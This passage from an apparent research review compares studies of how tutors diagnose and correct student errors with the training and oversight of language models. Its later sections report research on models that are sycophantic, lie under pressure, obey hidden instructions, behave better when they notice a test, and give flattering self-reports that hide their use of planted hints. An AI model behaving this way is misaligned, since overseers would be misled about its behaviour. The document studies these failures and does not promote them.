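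The subjects were one class of 9-year-olds, divided into two groups with matching scores on a written subtraction test. Each child had two 30-minute sessions with one version of SUMIT and then took an equivalent test. The group with diagnosis gained 0.75 standard deviations and the other group gained 0.30, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures measure each group's improvement over its own earlier score, so they are not directly comparable with effect sizes that compare two groups. The number of bugs in the children's answers fell significantly more in the group with diagnosis, though that analysis left out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 on the first test and so had almost nothing to correct.

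Most of the effect came from a few weak pupils, including one who went from 5 correct answers to 30. Nicolson thinks that stronger pupils' errors were often slips, which they could correct as soon as they heard the tone. A weaker pupil who hears only that an answer is wrong may invent a way around the difficulty, much as in Repair Theory, and end up with a new bug. This explanation is plausible, but one class divided in two is too small a sample to test it.

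The children who got diagnosis also got help sooner, although Nicolson calls diagnosis the only difference between the versions. Unless they asked for help, the others normally had to make three errors on a sum before the program explained anything. A reminder to add the carried 1 is also useful to anyone stuck at that step, whatever the reason. The advantage may therefore be due to prompt, specific help instead of diagnosis. A fairer control group would have received an immediate reminder of the correct step after any error.

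### What a tutor gains from knowing the learner

Tutors can also use information about a learner without diagnosing any particular error. Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2006), in *How to Make Instructional Explanations in Human Tutoring More Effective*, tested this with 30 pairs of psychology students. In each pair, an advanced student who knew clinical psychology but had no training as a tutor taught a first-year student. They typed to each other from separate rooms about how psychologists explain depression and phobias.

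In half the pairs, the tutor's screen showed ratings of the learner's knowledge, based on an earlier test. The ratings were low, moderate or high, and covered clinical psychology in general, the theory under discussion, and two of the theory's technical concepts. The researchers asked these tutors to keep the ratings in mind. The other tutors saw no ratings.

Afterwards, both groups of learners did about equally well on multiple-choice questions about the concepts. But the learners whose tutors had seen the ratings were much better at applying the theories to new cases, such as explaining how a woman developed a fear of flying. They also expressed fewer false beliefs in those answers and asked fewer follow-up questions during the session. The ratings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the application scores.

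These tutors had something close to a crude overlay model. The screen showed them none of their learners' misconceptions, yet the learners ended up with fewer of them. The ratings probably helped the tutors pitch their explanations at the right level. The result supports adapting to the learner, but it does not show that tutors need to find out what a learner wrongly believes. The evidence on misconceptions is also weaker than it looks, because Nückles and colleagues counted them in the same answers they scored for correctness and had no earlier count for comparison.

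Getting to know a learner over time helped less. In an experiment on physics tutoring, some tutors kept the same learner for all four parts of a session, while others changed learners for each part. The two groups of learners did equally well overall. Those who kept the same tutor did better only on concepts that first came up in the last part, and the researchers found no evidence that tutors used what they had learned about the learner. One difference between the two experiments is that Nückles and colleagues gave tutors a finished assessment, whereas the physics tutors had to form their own while teaching and then decide how to use it.

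### Refuting a misconception

The most extensive evidence for addressing a false belief directly comes from refutation texts, which state a common misconception, say that it is wrong, and explain the correct view. A refutation text about the seasons might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun, say that this is false, and explain that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. An ordinary text would give only the explanation, so reading one is like being retaught in writing.

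*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found an average effect size of 0.41 in favour of refutation. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who read a refutation text score above the average of those who learned in other ways. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 294 effect sizes from 76 studies, including unpublished ones, and also found a consistent advantage over texts without refutation. None of the 26 features of the texts, readers and studies that it checked changed the size of the effect.

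Danielson and colleagues describe three explanations. The first is that readers become dissatisfied with their old idea when they see it set against a better one. The second is that learning something new does not erase an old belief, so both may remain in memory. Mentioning them close together makes the reader think of both at once, which gives the correct idea a better chance of coming to mind next time. The third is a medical analogy, in which a refutation treats people who already believe a false claim and vaccinates those who have not met it yet.

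The combined results are good evidence that rebutting a misconception works better than just stating the truth, at least for single claims. But the author rebuts a belief because it is common, without diagnosing individual readers, and everyone gets the same text, including people who never held the belief. If most pupils in a class share a misconception, a teacher can refute it for the whole class and get much of the benefit without finding out which pupils have it. Individual diagnosis adds most when people get the same question wrong for many different reasons, as in subtraction.

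### Procedures and concepts

The results might be consistent if targeted repair mattered more for concepts than for procedures. Sleeman and colleagues limited their conclusion to the teaching of rules, while refutation texts deal with beliefs about the world. One reason to expect a difference is that a pupil who learns the correct way to borrow can use it in place of the faulty one. But someone can learn that the Earth's axis is tilted and still believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun, since the two ideas do not obviously conflict. The experiment by Nückles and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation, because the two groups of learners knew the concepts equally well and differed only when they had to apply them.

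Nicolson's results fit less well, since borrowing is as procedural as algebra. The distinction is also hard to apply to some errors. The pupil who read 6X as 6 + X used a faulty procedure because they misunderstood the notation, and showing them the standard steps again might not help. A study of about 125 hours of tutoring found that, even within physics, students learned some pieces of knowledge only if the tutor stressed the general principle, and others only if the tutor first explained why the student's error was wrong.

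The studies also differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Sleeman and colleagues used human tutors, Nicolson used a program, and the refutation studies used written texts, each with its own control group. A proper test would take procedural and conceptual errors in one subject, assign pupils who make each kind either to have the error explained or to be retaught, and give both groups equal time. None of these experiments did this. The idea that the value of diagnosis depends on whether an error is procedural or conceptual is reasonable, but it is still a guess.

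### Choosing training data by missing skill

Language models make controlled comparisons easier, because researchers can train copies of the same model in different ways. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) used MATH, a collection of 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems from school mathematics competitions. The researchers started with small models that had already trained so much on such problems that more of the same training barely helped. They used 1,000 of the test problems for diagnosis and the other 4,000 for the final test.

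The method needs a list of mathematical skills and a record of which training problems use each one, both of which a larger language model had already produced. It then has three stages:

1. The small model, called the student, attempts the 1,000 problems. A separate model scores each step of its solutions. A problem counts as difficult if the last step, the average step or any single step scores too low, so this stage does not need an answer key.
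2. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, acts as the teacher. It reads the student's solutions to the difficult problems and lists the skills that were missing from each. Together these lists form a profile of the student's weaknesses.
3. The researchers choose training problems that use the missing skills, with more problems for skills that were missing more often. In a more expensive version, the teacher writes new problems on those skills, and the researchers keep those where at least two of its own solutions agree.

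He and colleagues give an example in which the student must find a constant in the equation of an ellipse. The student gets the geometry right but fails to solve the simple equation at the end and concludes that the constant could have any value. Choosing training problems by their similarity to this one would produce more ellipse problems. The teacher instead lists equation solving as the missing skill, so the student gets equations to solve.

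One control selected problems by resemblance. Others used the original training problems, with either the original solutions or solutions the teacher had rewritten. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model then solved. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B each have about three billion weights. The middle column covers only the test problems that counted as difficult for Llama.

| Further training | Llama, all problems | Llama, difficult problems | Qwen, all problems |
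|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 18.2 | 55.8 |
| Original problems and solutions | 44.8 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| Original problems, rewritten solutions | 45.2 | 23.9 | 56.6 |
| Problems selected by similarity | 46.0 | 26.5 | 57.5 |
| Problems selected by missing skill | 51.5 | 26.6 | 58.4 |
| New problems written by similarity | 48.8 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| New problems written by missing skill | 50.2 | 31.7 | 59.4 |

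For Llama, selection by missing skill clearly beat the alternatives. The teacher's rewritten solutions cannot explain that advantage, because the control that used them gained only 1.2 points. For Qwen, the advantage over selection by similarity was much smaller, at 0.9 points, and could be due to chance.

The middle column is harder to explain. He and colleagues built the profile from difficult problems, yet the two ways of selecting data did about equally well on those, at 26.6% and 26.5%. Almost all of the advantage from selecting by skill must therefore have come from the rest of the test. This may be because the skills that the profiles most often listed as missing were basic ones, such as rearranging equations. Practice on those should help with easy problems as much as hard ones. Newly written problems on the missing skills did improve results on difficult problems.

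He and colleagues also tried a reward-based training method that compares a model's successful and unsuccessful attempts without diagnosing errors. On its own, this method brought Llama only to 45.4%, well below the targeted training. It brought Qwen to 61.6%, more than either kind of targeted training achieved, and selecting data by missing skill beforehand raised Qwen's score only to 62.8%. How much targeting adds seems to depend a good deal on the model and on what else its developers do.

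The diagnosis here is shallow by the standards of BUGGY, which looks for a faulty rule that would predict the student's next wrong answer. "Solving equations" only identifies a gap in the student's skills, and the student gets more practice without an explanation of the mistake. The method is most like the Cognitive Tutors' use of a pupil's skill meter to choose exercises. The study shows that choosing practice to suit the learner can work for a language model, but it does not test whether finding the misconception would work better.

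It also depends on the teacher being stronger than the student. GPT-4o-mini has to recognise what is missing from a solution, and in the more expensive version it also has to write and solve new problems. If the student were the better mathematician, the teacher might list a skill as missing because it could not follow a correct but unfamiliar argument. Checking that two of the teacher's solutions agree would not catch an error that the teacher makes consistently.

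### Repairing alignment failures

Overseers are often concerned with behaviour that developers do not want, not just with missing skills. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied whether AI agents could find ways to correct such behaviour by further training. The study covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. These include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion), obeying instructions hidden in a document, and deception, which here means stating under pressure something the model otherwise treats as false. The agents worked on small open models with two to seven billion weights.

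For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and write a short paper on why the failure happens and why the method should help. It would then train the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. The combined score was zero if the model failed to improve on any one benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

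The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and 74% of their methods used text that the small model had produced itself. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all reduced the failure in Petri, an auditing tool that holds longer conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

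The work on deception shows what such a repair involves. The small model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but would go along with a document that said Sydney. Teaching it more geography would not have helped, because it already knew the answer. The best method trained it to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. This risked teaching it to contradict whatever text it was given, so the agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model's answer then had to depend on whether the statement was true.

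A comparison with human researchers makes it less clear that diagnosis explains this success. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The best human idea for deception used the same diagnosis and basic remedy as the agents' best method. The agents' method closed 82% of the gap, while Anthropic puts the human researchers' figure at 20%. Only the agents could test and revise their methods. Their figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. Still, the large difference is probably due more to repeated testing than to a better understanding of the cause.

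Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets reached similar scores. An expert's view of the problem gave the agents no measurable advantage, though this does not mean that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same earlier research. The short papers explain why each failure happens, but the scores measure whether the training worked, not whether the explanation was right. An agent can find a good repair despite a wrong diagnosis as long as it can measure the behaviour and try again.

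The nearest equivalent to reteaching is a non-adaptive control. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that its automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) more than non-adaptive methods did. This supports adjusting the training to the failure but, as with SUMIT, does not show which part of the adjustment mattered.

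In another test by Chen and colleagues, the repairer was weaker than the model it repaired. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The gap in ability was small, however. Sonnet 5 had also used the audit's scores to choose its methods, so 65% may overstate the improvement in general behaviour.

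### What a targeted fix can miss or damage

A repair may change only the behaviour that the test measures. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve the score on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Using several benchmarks reduced the problem but did not remove it. In another run, on sycophancy, the agents had to propose more original methods. The winning method did at least as well as the usual methods on the benchmarks, but did worse in the Petri conversations.

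Correcting one failure can also make another worse. Training a model to give consistent answers, as in the repair for deception, works only if the answers it starts with are good. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, which found that this kind of training can strengthen a model's existing bad tendencies. Chen's team therefore treated all ten failures together in the early version of Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse or made the model refuse harmless requests more often. They also rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, because a model that behaves better only when it notices a test would appear to have been repaired.

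General retraining can do damage too. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training Qwen again on the original problems and solutions lowered its score from 55.8% to 50.0%, even though the training covered the same subject as the test. A teacher who explains a method again may waste some of the pupil's time, but is unlikely to make the pupil much worse at mathematics. Every round of training changes weights that a language model also uses for other things, so an overseer has to check for side effects whether the training is targeted or not.

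Those checks cover only what somebody thought to measure. Chen and colleagues tested for losses in three areas of ability and say their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't test. They did not find out whether the repairs would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also point out that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research automated in this way could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. The risk is greatest on tasks that people cannot judge well, because they may miss the agents' mistakes.

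## What human tutors notice and what they miss

A tutor has to notice a mistake before repairing it, but can notice it without knowing where it came from. One pupil turned 6X = 3X + 12 into 9X = 12. Any tutor who can solve the equation will notice the error, and a good one may identify the missing change of sign as its cause. Knowing what the pupil believes is harder. The pupil may think that terms always keep their sign when they move, or may have known the rule but forgotten it this time. The pupil may also hold false beliefs that have not yet led to a wrong answer.

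Researchers long assumed that human tutors succeed partly because they can do all of this. When they tested this, they found that tutors noticed errors well but knew surprisingly little about what their pupils believed.

### Tutors' pictures of their pupils

Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, had 11 biology and nursing undergraduates, all new to tutoring, each teach two eighth-graders about the human circulatory system. They taught one pupil however they liked. With the other, they could only prompt for further explanation, without giving any information about the subject. Twice in each session, the pupil drew and explained the path of blood through the body while the tutor drew and described what they thought the pupil believed. Equipment failures left usable data from 15 pairs, five from free tutoring and ten from prompting.

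The researchers first scored the drawings and comments against a list of 38 correct pieces of knowledge. The pupils lacked 46% of these pieces, and the tutors recognised 63% of the gaps. The tutors detected only 7% of the incorrect ideas the pupils expressed. In effect, the tutors had an incomplete overlay model of each pupil and almost no record of misconceptions.

Tutors did better when they could only prompt. They recognised 70% of the gaps but only 13% of the incorrect ideas, compared with 54% and 0% when they taught freely. The higher figure for gaps may not reflect better diagnosis, because a tutor who hasn't explained something has less reason to think the pupil knows it. That doesn't explain the improvement on incorrect ideas, because tutors had to describe those specifically. But the numbers are small, and every tutor taught freely first, so practice may also have helped.

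Jeong and colleagues also examined how often the tutor identified a pupil's whole mental model, meaning the pupil's overall picture of how the circulatory system works. Pupils commonly form one of seven models. In a single-loop model, for example, blood travels from the heart to the body and back, while the most accurate model adds a second loop through the lungs. The tutor identified a pupil's model 82% of the time when it was the most accurate one, but only 15% of the time when it was any other.

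The 82% is weak evidence of skill, because the tutors tended to assume that pupils had the accurate model. A tutor who assumed this about everyone would be right about all the pupils who had it and wrong about the rest. Overall, the tutors were right 53% of the time, which implies that the pupils had the accurate model in about 57% of cases. A tutor who ignored the pupils and always guessed the accurate model would therefore have done slightly better.

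Jeong and colleagues conclude that novice tutors seem to assume that pupils know whatever the tutor has told them. In later work, the same researchers again found that tutors overestimated their pupils' correct understanding and underestimated their incorrect understanding. According to Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2011) in *Does Teaching Experience Help?*, Jeong and colleagues explain this by suggesting that tutors judge a pupil's understanding by starting from their own. This lets tutors check which of their own ideas the pupil shares, but it is a poor way to discover the pupil's ideas that they have never held.

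### Whether experience or training helps

The tutors in these studies were beginners, so perhaps experienced teachers know their pupils better. Herppich and colleagues compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 university biology students. The two groups did about equally well on a test on the circulatory system, so any difference between them more likely came from teaching experience than from subject knowledge.

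Each tutor worked through a 59-sentence text with one seventh-grader. Halfway through and at the end, the pupil drew the circulatory system and the tutor drew what the pupil seemed to believe. The researchers scored both drawings from 0 to 11, where 10 or more meant a correct mental model.

| | Pupils' average score | Tutors' average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, halfway | 6.10 | 8.29 | 2.19 |
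| Teachers, at the end | 8.05 | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Student tutors, halfway | 6.88 | 7.92 | 1.04 |
| Student tutors, at the end | 7.84 | 10.12 | 2.28 |

The teachers were not significantly more accurate at either point. The student tutors became less accurate as the session went on, because their estimates rose faster than their pupils' understanding. By the end, the pupils' scores still varied widely, but nearly all the tutors' estimates were close to 10. Most tutors apparently assumed that the lesson had worked.

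Experience did help the teachers know how far to trust their own judgement. When tutors rated the accuracy of their estimates, the teachers who rated themselves higher were more accurate. The student tutors' ratings were higher overall but unrelated to their accuracy. Both groups felt more accurate at the end than halfway through.

If talking too much keeps tutors from learning about their pupils, asking more questions might help. Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2013), in *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes*, tested this with 39 university biology students. Twenty of them took a 45-minute course that taught them to avoid long explanations, ask more questions and respond to what the pupil said. The other 19 read a short text about how hard it is to judge a pupil's understanding.

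The course changed how the tutors taught. Their pupils revealed an average of 71 errors and gaps per session, compared with 32 for the other tutors' pupils. When one tutor asked what the lung does, for example, the pupil answered that it filters the blood. After the session, each pupil took a 16-question multiple-choice test, and the tutor predicted which answers the pupil would choose. The trained tutors predicted about 8.1 answers correctly and the untrained tutors about 8.2.

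Across the experiment, the tutors who had heard more errors made worse predictions. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar way of tutoring left the tutors with little attention for what the pupils were saying. Alternatively, pupils who made many errors may have been harder to predict, since a tutor who expects correct answers will do best with a pupil who gives them.

The errors an overseer collects by questioning a model thousands of times are useful only if the overseer, or a program, can use them to make predictions.

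### "Do you understand?"

Ordinary tutoring conversations give a tutor few chances to learn what a pupil believes. Graesser, Person and Magliano (1995), in *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring*, analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students taught undergraduates research methods, and 22 in which high-school students taught algebra to seventh-graders. None of the tutors had much training in how to tutor. After a tutor asked a question, the conversation usually went through five steps:

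1. The tutor asks the question. In one case, it was what a factorial design is (an experiment that varies two or more things at once).
2. The student answers. This student said that the design has two variables.
3. The tutor gives brief feedback, here just "Uh-huh".
4. Tutor and student improve the answer together. The tutor said that there are two or more independent variables and one, then paused, and the student supplied "dependent variable".
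5. The tutor checks that the student has understood. This tutor asked "Do you see that?", and the student agreed.

In classrooms, teachers normally stop after the third step, and Graesser and colleagues suggest that the other two steps may help explain why tutoring works better. But a tutor may still find out little about what a student knows. In the example, the student contributed two words that the tutor's sentence had made easy to guess, then said yes. Overall, the tutors contributed more information to the answers than the students did, even though the tutors had asked the questions.

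At the fifth step, 92% of the time, tutors only asked whether the student understood. They asked a simple follow-up question 7% of the time, and hardly ever set a problem to check. One tutor did set a problem, about two people's earnings, just after a student had said twice that word problems were no trouble. The student then admitted that they couldn't write the equations.

In *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994) used the research methods sessions to find out which of a student's remarks a tutor should trust. They correlated what students said in tutoring with their exam scores and final course grades. Correlations run from −1 to 1 and are close to 0 when two measures are unrelated.

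About a third of the tutors' questions were ones such as "Do you understand?" Students said yes to 57% of these and no to 7%, and left the rest unanswered. Students with higher examination scores more often said they did not understand (a correlation of 0.42), while the proportion of yes answers had almost no correlation with scores (0.07).

The quality of students' answers to questions about the subject was more informative. When a tutor asked what a t-test is, a complete answer was that it is a statistical procedure for determining whether two groups' averages differ. A vague answer included the phrase "two samples and all", and a wrong one was that the test detects an interaction. Students with a larger share of wrong, vague or missing answers tended to score lower on the examination (a correlation of −0.52). These correlations come from only about 25 students and three tutors, so their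 exact size is uncertain.

An earlier study of students working on physics problems found a similar pattern. Of the good students' comments on their own understanding, 45% were negative, compared with 15% of the poor students' comments. The good students' doubts were also more specific. One wondered whether the problem should include acceleration due to gravity, while a typical comment from a poor student was "What should I do now?"

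Students give these misleading answers partly because it takes some knowledge of a subject to see what you have failed to grasp, and partly out of politeness, since telling a tutor that you don't understand can sound like a complaint about the explanation. Tutors may also avoid hard questions so as not to embarrass a student. *Pragmatics and Pedagogy* (Person, Kreuz and colleagues, 1995) argues that such ordinary rules of conversation can get in the way of effective tutoring.

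The practical advice for tutors is to set a problem and judge the answer, but this requires someone who can judge it. Person and colleagues graded the answers themselves because grading required detailed knowledge of research methods. An overseer without that sort of knowledge may have little to go on except the model's own assurance that its answer is right.

### Noticing an error and teaching the method again

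VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews several decades of research on tutors who know their subject. These tutors spot errors quite accurately and rarely let one pass. In one study, they followed up 95% of the errors that students did not immediately catch. They can also usually tell which parts of the correct method a student has yet to master.

Human tutors are much worse at identifying a student's misconceptions than at noticing which correct ideas the student lacks. They rarely ask questions that would reveal a particular misconception. Telling them about one seldom improves their teaching, as in the experiments by Sleeman and colleagues, although telling them which correct ideas a student lacks does help. When a student makes an error, they generally teach the correct method again. VanLehn compares them to a computer tutor with an overlay model.

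Untrained tutors may not tell students about their errors. Graesser and colleagues found that the tutors they studied directly acknowledged only 24% of students' errors. More often the tutors worked the right answer into the conversation, gave a hint or began a long explanation. Only 3% of the tutors' contributions dealt with the misconceptions behind errors.

Tutors do roughly distinguish slips from misunderstandings. According to VanLehn, they tend to correct an obvious slip, such as a typing error, directly. If an error might come from a misunderstanding, they more often pause and ask questions so that the student can find and correct it. This distinction takes far less diagnosis than BUGGY's search for the exact faulty procedure.

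Some tutors do diagnose misconceptions. In studies from the 1970s, tutors questioned students about the causes of rainfall in different parts of the world until they found a misconception, then addressed it. If a student denied that the Cascade Mountains affect rainfall in Oregon, for example, the tutor might ask how the Andes could then affect rainfall in the Amazon. VanLehn thinks this approach may be peculiar to that style of teaching. His claim that tutors rarely diagnose misconceptions doesn't settle how well they could do it with suitable tasks and training.

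This casts doubt on the premise that tutoring works by diagnosing and repairing hidden errors. VanLehn instead attributes its success to tutors keeping students engaged, matching the amount of help to the stage a student has reached, and giving feedback on the student's work. A tutor can do all this without knowing any of the student's false beliefs. These findings don't justify overseers ignoring misconceptions, because the tutors in this research knew the correct answers and could keep teaching until the student produced them.

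### What this means for people who teach machines

VanLehn wrote the chapter for a meeting about teaching robots and software agents through natural interaction. Participants generally imagined a person explaining a task, watching the machine attempt it, and helping it work out what had gone wrong. VanLehn uses research on tutors to predict how well people would do each of these.

People like explaining things and tend to think a clear explanation should be enough, so they may become frustrated when a machine still makes mistakes. They should be good at watching its attempts, because tutors are good at comparing a student's work with what they would do themselves. But their habit of softening criticism may be a problem, since a pause or a tactful question might not signal an error to a machine.

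VanLehn expects people to be worst at helping a machine find the cause of its errors. The chapter proposes giving more of this work to the machine, which would invent its own test cases and use them to correct the faults its tutor points out. Since people will keep asking "Do you understand?", the machine should also monitor its own understanding well and express specific doubts, as the good physics students did.

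Training by reward already divides the work in roughly this way, and a numerical score avoids the problem of tactful criticism. But the person must still recognise poor work, and the machine must draw the right lesson from the criticism. VanLehn's prediction that people will be good at monitoring applies to tasks they can do themselves. On tasks they cannot do, they may not even notice the errors, let alone diagnose them.

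### Overseers who expect the model to be right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge a model's answers on subjects they know little about. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. The researchers worried that people who expect a capable model to be right would look for reasons to agree with it.

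In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People gave an answer and a probability that it was right, discussed the question with the language model GPT-3.5, and then could change their minds. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, would get three of the four right.

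Before the conversation, people were right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. However, they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining information from different questions, or did both. Catching contradictions is useful, but the researchers point out that it would fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deception.

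Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate than the other participants on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. The arguments may have made them consider an alternative they would otherwise have ignored.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelance workers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they recorded their initial opinion, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, recorded their opinion again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its answers were correct 75% of the time.

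Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. For a question about how to say in Lojban that someone could only cry at a funeral, it suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the possible translations. The suggestions did not help, as people who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

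People became more confident in the model's answer after doing research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a second wave of participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even if that support did not settle the question.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. If a model is usually right, it makes sense to give its answer a lot of weight. The online material about the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been misleading, in which case even unbiased research would have led people to the same wrong answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to study the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

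The study also included ten people who worked without AI, though the researchers recruited them separately. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the participants who had seen the model's answers, which were right three times out of four. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. A group this small shows little more than that some people could answer the questions well by themselves.

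Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had done better with a model's help than either they or the model did alone. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy only helps when people know things the model doesn't, so it should become less useful as models improve.

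Like tutors, overseers thus seem to credit the learner with too much, but for a different reason. Tutors overestimate pupils because they start from their own correct understanding, while the people in these experiments lacked that understanding and relied on the model's reputation instead. A tutor who misjudges a pupil's beliefs will usually still notice the next wrong answer, but these participants often missed the model's wrong answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, but better ones may make the problem worse. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate when the models had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

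### What models report about themselves

An overseer who cannot judge a model's work may be tempted to ask the model whether it understands, or how it would behave. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites research showing that models can largely identify which questions they can answer. At least on factual questions, they do this better than many of the students who told their tutors they understood.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports mixed evidence on whether a model has information about itself that an outsider cannot easily get. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But in another experiment, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it gave those sentences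 no better than other models' judgements did.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) adds that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. A pupil might say "I probably mix up my signs" because the teacher said everyone does. The remark could be true even if the pupil had never noticed the mistake. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore argues that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence from the model's internal workings.

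In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' behaviour with the models' own predictions of whether they would, for example, give in when a user disagreed with them, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. The predictions contained some information, but the models did just as well when asked about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The models seemed to be drawing on a general theory of how AI assistants behave.

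More capable models did not show detectably better self-knowledge. When asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general, models also gave more flattering answers and understated harmful behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own past behaviour, which improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict.

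Asking a model to explain an answer after the fact has similar problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. People's explanations are unreliable too. In classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

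An overseer who isn't an expert can still check some of a model's reports about itself. To test a report that it won't give in to pressure, the overseer can object to its answers a few hundred times and count how often it changes them. But checking a report that it has understood a proof still requires someone who can judge the proof.

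## Feedback on answers, on steps and on reasoning

An overseer who doesn't trust a model's reports about itself can examine its work instead. How much the overseer learns depends on how much of that work is visible. VanLehn's 1987 review of student models sorts tutoring systems into three levels by how much of the student's work is visible to them.

At the lowest level, the tutor receives only the pupil's final answer. At the middle level, it also receives the intermediate steps, such as the equations the pupil writes on the way to X = 12.88. At the highest level, it approximates the pupil's mental states, including the goals and choices behind each step, by asking questions or making the pupil choose from menus.

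VanLehn thought that perhaps the most important difference between student models was how much of the student's work the tutor could see, because a tutor with less information has a harder inference to make. His examples are three programming tutors. PROUST received only the first complete program a student submitted, without any scratch work. Spade, which its designer never finished, would have tracked every edit the student made. The Lisp Tutor offered menus of goals, strategies and fragments of code, so a student's selections revealed much of the plan behind the program.

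A tutor could see every line of a pupil's algebra and comment only on the answer. Experiments on the effects of tutoring mostly compare what tutors respond to, rather than what they see.

### Four kinds of tutoring compared

Researchers long expected students to learn more from finer feedback. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, calls this the interaction granularity hypothesis. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, give the commonly assumed effect sizes: about 0.3 for programs that respond only to answers, 1 for intelligent tutoring systems and 2 for human tutors.

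VanLehn tested these beliefs in a 2011 review of the experiments. He divided tutoring into four kinds. In answer-based tutoring, the student works on paper, types in the answer and gets hints and feedback only on that answer. Step-based tutoring responds to each step, as the algebra tutor does. Substep-based tutoring can also discuss the reasoning behind a step, usually in a typed conversation. The fourth kind is human tutoring.

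*Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) lists the results for every pairing. In the table, a positive effect size favours the kind of tutoring in the first column.

| Tutoring | Compared with | Number of comparisons | Average effect size | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based | no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
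| Substep-based | no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human | no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
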